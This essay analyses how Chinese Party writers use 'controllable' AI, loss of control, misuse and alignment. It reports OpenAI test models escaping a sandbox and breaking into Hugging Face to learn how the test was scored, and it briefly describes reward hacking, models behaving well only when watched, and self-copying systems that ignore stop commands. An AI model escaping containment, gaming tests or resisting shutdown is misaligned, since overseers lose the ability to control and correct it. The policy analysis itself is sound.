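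Su and Jia also object to the Cold War story that comes with the comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union barely traded with each other, while the American and Chinese economies are heavily interdependent. Talk of a nuclear-style race makes cooperation harder, encourages secrecy, and can frighten the public into supporting aggressive policies. They add that some people, such as American hawks, choose the analogy because it supports a policy they already want.

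Much of this does not apply to Weng, whose comparison is to a complicated machine that its own operators failed to control. A reactor accident at a civilian power station can happen without an enemy or an arms race, and Weng doesn't propose keeping AI from other countries or banning open-source models.

The point about AI's spread does apply to Weng's proposal. Chernobyl happened at one reactor with a known operator and location, whereas thousands of companies may run copies of the same AI model, and the same fault could appear in all of them on the same day. Weng recognizes part of this problem, which is why he wants a worldwide freeze. But once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can reliably freeze every copy. Physically cutting off a machine has a similar limit, because someone has to know where it is.

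Su and Jia's warning against policy driven by fear applies even more directly to Weng's design. They note that public worry about AI has come from experts' warnings, not actual disasters. Weng names his worst case after one of the most frightening accidents in history and then tells designers to assume it will happen. Readers could easily become more alarmed than his evidence justifies.

Su and Jia advise people to learn to live with uncertainty about AI, but ignorance of what might go wrong is also a reason for caution. They say AI is hard to control because it needs no rare materials like uranium, yet they acknowledge that large language models have made computing power a bottleneck. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so regulators could inspect those companies even if they can't track every copy of the models afterwards.

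Civilian nuclear history also offers a precedent that neither paper uses. Soviet officials said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. A similar duty to report serious AI failures would be a much smaller burden than Weng's worldwide freeze, and the freeze couldn't work without it.

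## What "controllable" means, and how loss of control and misuse are framed

Weng wants a physical cut-off so that people can stop an AI system that no longer responds to them. Party leaders also ask for "controllable" (可控) AI, but the word alone doesn't specify who should control what. Writers on AI use it in at least three ways.

### Supply control, state control and human control

Supply control is China's ability to build and maintain technology without foreign suppliers. Chinese writers usually call this "independent and controllable" (自主可控). State control is the government's power over the companies and people who develop and use AI. For example, regulators can make a developer label a model's output or take the model offline. Human control means that an AI system does what people intend and that they can correct or stop it when it doesn't.

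Xi used "controllable" in more than one of these ways in a single speech to the Politburo on 25 April 2025. In CSIS's translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, he called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, and for an "autonomous, controllable" system of AI hardware and software. "Autonomous" here means independent of foreigners, not machines acting alone. Later he asked for laws, ethical standards and a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI was safe, reliable and controllable.

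The passage on chips is about supply. The later one is less clear and could cover both misuse and loss of control, because laws bind developers and users, while monitoring and emergency response could also apply to a machine that causes harm on its own. Xi had already used the formula with the Politburo in October 2018, next to a call to protect the people's interests and national security. A *People's Daily* essay of June 2026 quotes that remark near its start.

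Xi was clearer at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In excerpts on Dangjian, a website run by the Party's propaganda department, he calls on countries to hold the security bottom line, prevent misuse, and always keep AI under human control. Misuse (滥用恶用) covers both careless and malicious use, and he lists it separately from human control. China News Service also reports him saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control (失控).

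The demand for human control comes immediately before Xi's objection to overstretching national security in AI, so he evidently doesn't regard such control as overstretching.

In the same passage, Xi mentions "endogenous and derivative" risks without explaining which are which. Zhang Hongshi, the head of the Guangxi academy, tries to sort them, putting made-up answers, data abuse and deepfakes among the internal and application risks, and the public dangers from loss of control and malicious misuse among the derivative ones. Classing loss of control as derivative seems odd, since it can result from how a system was trained, which is clearly an internal problem.

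### What counts as loss of control

Chinese writers have no established definition of loss of control for AI, according to Li Qiang's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li, a military law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law (not the premier of the same name), wrote the entry for a research center at Tsinghua University. Li proposes calling an AI system out of control if it doesn't operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

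The "or" makes this definition very broad. It would include a translation app that gets a menu wrong, because the app failed to do what people intended, even though nobody has lost control of it. The second half is closer to what most people fear, and would cover a system that behaves well now but that nobody could stop later.

Li's examples are even more varied. One comes from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a possible future system that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. Another passage in the framework concerns "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where terrorists use AI to learn how to make a weapon and existing weapons controls stop working. This second case involves human misuse and failed regulation rather than an AI system escaping human control.

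Weng is the only School author known to discuss loss of control in AI at any length. He uses the term to mean autonomous systems escaping control, and treats social disorder as a result. The School's teachers may use the term differently.

Party media had a real case to discuss in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?* (2026), on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan explains that researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits to measure their full ability, but had barred direct access to the internet. The models exploited a flaw to get online, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way in. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. (METR, an independent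 evaluator, found in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing answer keys.)

Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law for cases like this. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also organizes, coordinates or plans its actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the specific act. By analogy, OpenAI had something like overall control, since it trained the models and planned the test, but it lacked effective control because nobody ordered the break-in. These tests help decide who is responsible for the damage, but not whether a system can be stopped.

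### Who can misuse AI

Chinese writing on misuse is mostly about private wrongdoers. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names terrorists, extremist forces and transnational crime groups. *Non-State Actors' Misuse of AI and Its Impact on International Security* (2026), by Li and published by the same Tsinghua center, defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies, universities and loose alliances of hackers. Li describes China's response as government supervision, corporate responsibility, industry self-discipline and public oversight. The paper treats the government as a supervisor and does not cover the government's own misuse of AI.

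Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, adds that the danger doesn't depend entirely on what users intend. AI models can gather scattered expert knowledge and explain it to an amateur. An extremist who once needed years of training might need much less, even without building their own AI.

### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* printed *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Eleven days later its website ran an extract under the title *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*. The essay's byline is Qing Yuan, with no affiliation, while the extract carries the name of a web column.

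Qing Yuan may be a writing group rather than a person. Tsai Wen-hsuan, a political scientist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, explains that personal-looking names in the Party press can stand for writing groups. "Zhong Zuwen", for instance, is shorthand for the Central Organization Department's writing group. It remains unclear who wrote the *Qiushi* essay, and nothing in it points to the Central Party School. The School ran *Qiushi* briefly after the journal's launch in 1988, but the journal now belongs to the Central Committee.

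Most of the essay is about ordinary difficulties in international cooperation. Qing Yuan describes fake recordings of politicians, criminals who used AI to attack water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then warns, much more strongly, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan gives no example there, though the Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate.

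An "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI systems improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, is less precise. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take it as an "intelligence burst", which might only mean rapid progress. The self-improvement reading fits the essay better, because Qing Yuan has already described advanced agents as showing signs of continuous self-evolution.

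Qing Yuan's remedies are milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants red lines, monitoring, emergency response, and AI that always stays under human control, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan says countries should build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is sensible diplomacy, but it postpones cooperation on the danger that Qing Yuan calls most alarming.

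### Controllability and alignment

Technical alignment researchers study whether an AI system's goals match what people intended. The two can differ because developers train a system by rewarding behavior they can measure. For example, if developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a test, the agent may learn to change the test.

A controllable system isn't necessarily an aligned one, since operators may be able to switch off a program that has the wrong goals. A capable system might also behave well only while it is being watched, in which case checking that it obeys a stop command would reveal little about its goals. Some researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a system's goals are bad. Chinese discussion of controllability is closer to their work than to alignment in the strict sense.

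Zhong's commentary discusses the alignment problem through Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and, without any malice, uses up the Earth to do it. Zhong argues that even if every instruction people give an AI system is safe, the result may not be, because the system can combine thousands of small steps in ways its designers never imagined.

The most direct discussion of alignment in these Party outlets comes from a scientist, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In a January 2026 *People's Daily* dialogue (Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, 2026), Zeng says the real long-term challenge is to align superintelligent AI with human expectations. Developers now train models partly on human feedback, so that they give more of the answers people prefer. Zeng doubts that this will work on a superintelligent system, and would rather have one that develops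 its own moral intuition and empathy. Zeng would also accept slightly slower progress in return for firmer safety.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, alignment researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues treat misaligned superintelligence and misuse as separate dangers, much as Xi separates human control from misuse. But they want governments to halt the development of dangerous capabilities, which neither Xi nor Qing Yuan proposes.

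Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. In Shanghai Xi said that the "common values" of humanity should shape AI's values, and the 2023 initiative lists these as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. At home, China's rules require generative AI to uphold the Party's core socialist values. A regulator might call a Chinese chatbot perfectly controllable when it refuses to answer a question about a political scandal, even though the user might complain that it doesn't do what people ask.

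### Three cases

An American model that does exactly what its Chinese users ask is under human control, but China lacks supply control because the company or the American government could withdraw the model. State control is partial at best, because Chinese regulators can block the service and punish people for using it but can't easily inspect the model or order the company to change it.

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on Chinese chips, registers it with the regulator, and finds that the model ignores commands to stop. The state has complete supply control and full legal power over the company. But if the model has copied itself to other machines, the company may be unable to obey an order to shut it down. State control over AI therefore depends on human control, which self-reliance cannot replace.

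In a *People's Daily* commentary of August 2026, Meng Fanzhe mixes two problems with the OpenAI models, that they were foreign and that they were out of control. Meng first takes the break-in as a sign that governance has fallen behind the technology. Meng then describes how several closed models couldn't help analyze the attack because of their safety guardrails, so Hugging Face's engineers ran a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. Meng concludes that open models can make AI safer.

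This is a fair point, since defenders do need tools that work in an emergency, but it is irrelevant to whether GLM-5.2 would stay under human control in a similar test. Attackers can also download open models, and Qing Yuan complains that criminals used open-source tools to mass-produce false content.

The last case is a police bureau that uses face recognition to track people who have filed complaints against the bureau. The technology is Chinese-made, the state controls its use, and the system reliably does what its operators want. All three kinds of control are present, and they make the abuse easier. Xi's word "misuse" is broad enough to cover this case, and China's Personal Information Protection Law limits what state bodies may do with personal data. But the usual lists of people who misuse AI don't include the police, and officials have little reason to add them under a doctrine that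 treats the Party and the people as one body. Alignment researchers may also miss this case if they only check whether a system follows its operator's intentions.

### Whether the security frame helps

On a hopeful reading, officials who worry about extreme AI risk can use language the Party already accepts if that risk belongs to national security. They can cite bottom-line thinking to justify preparing for an unlikely disaster, and Xi's Shanghai speech to justify testing models for signs of escape. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan was judging the language, and may not think the security frame itself is helpful. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

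The other reading is that the frame puts the Party's rule first and encourages a race. If dependence on foreign AI is a threat, any delay to Chinese AI, even a pause for safety testing, prolongs that threat. Yu Xiaohui, president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, wrote in *Qiushi* in May 2026 that accelerating AI is a strategic question for China. Zhao Minglan, a little-known commentator, argues that the party-state treats AI as a tool of national security and a new source of legitimacy, and that rulers who lose public trust tend to use technology to keep order. Zhao reasons from how states generally behave and offers little evidence about safety policy.

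Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Xiao thinks changes like this have weakened international cooperation on safety by drawing AI into geopolitical rivalry, and wants governments to say clearly which AI risks really are matters of national security.

The race reading explains more of what the leadership says. Only one of the six paragraphs summarizing Xi's April 2025 remarks is about risk, and most of the others are about catching up, industry and talent. That reading explains less well why *Qiushi* would print a warning about human survival. Zhong used the OpenAI case to blame America's market-led approach, but Qing Yuan's sentence mentions no country and would apply equally to Chinese laboratories.

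A better test would be a decision that puts China at a competitive disadvantage. For example, regulators might hold back a leading Chinese model because it had failed a loss-of-control test, even though an American rival was about to release its own. Zeng's preference for a slower pace would support such a decision, but none of these writers reports that regulators have made one.
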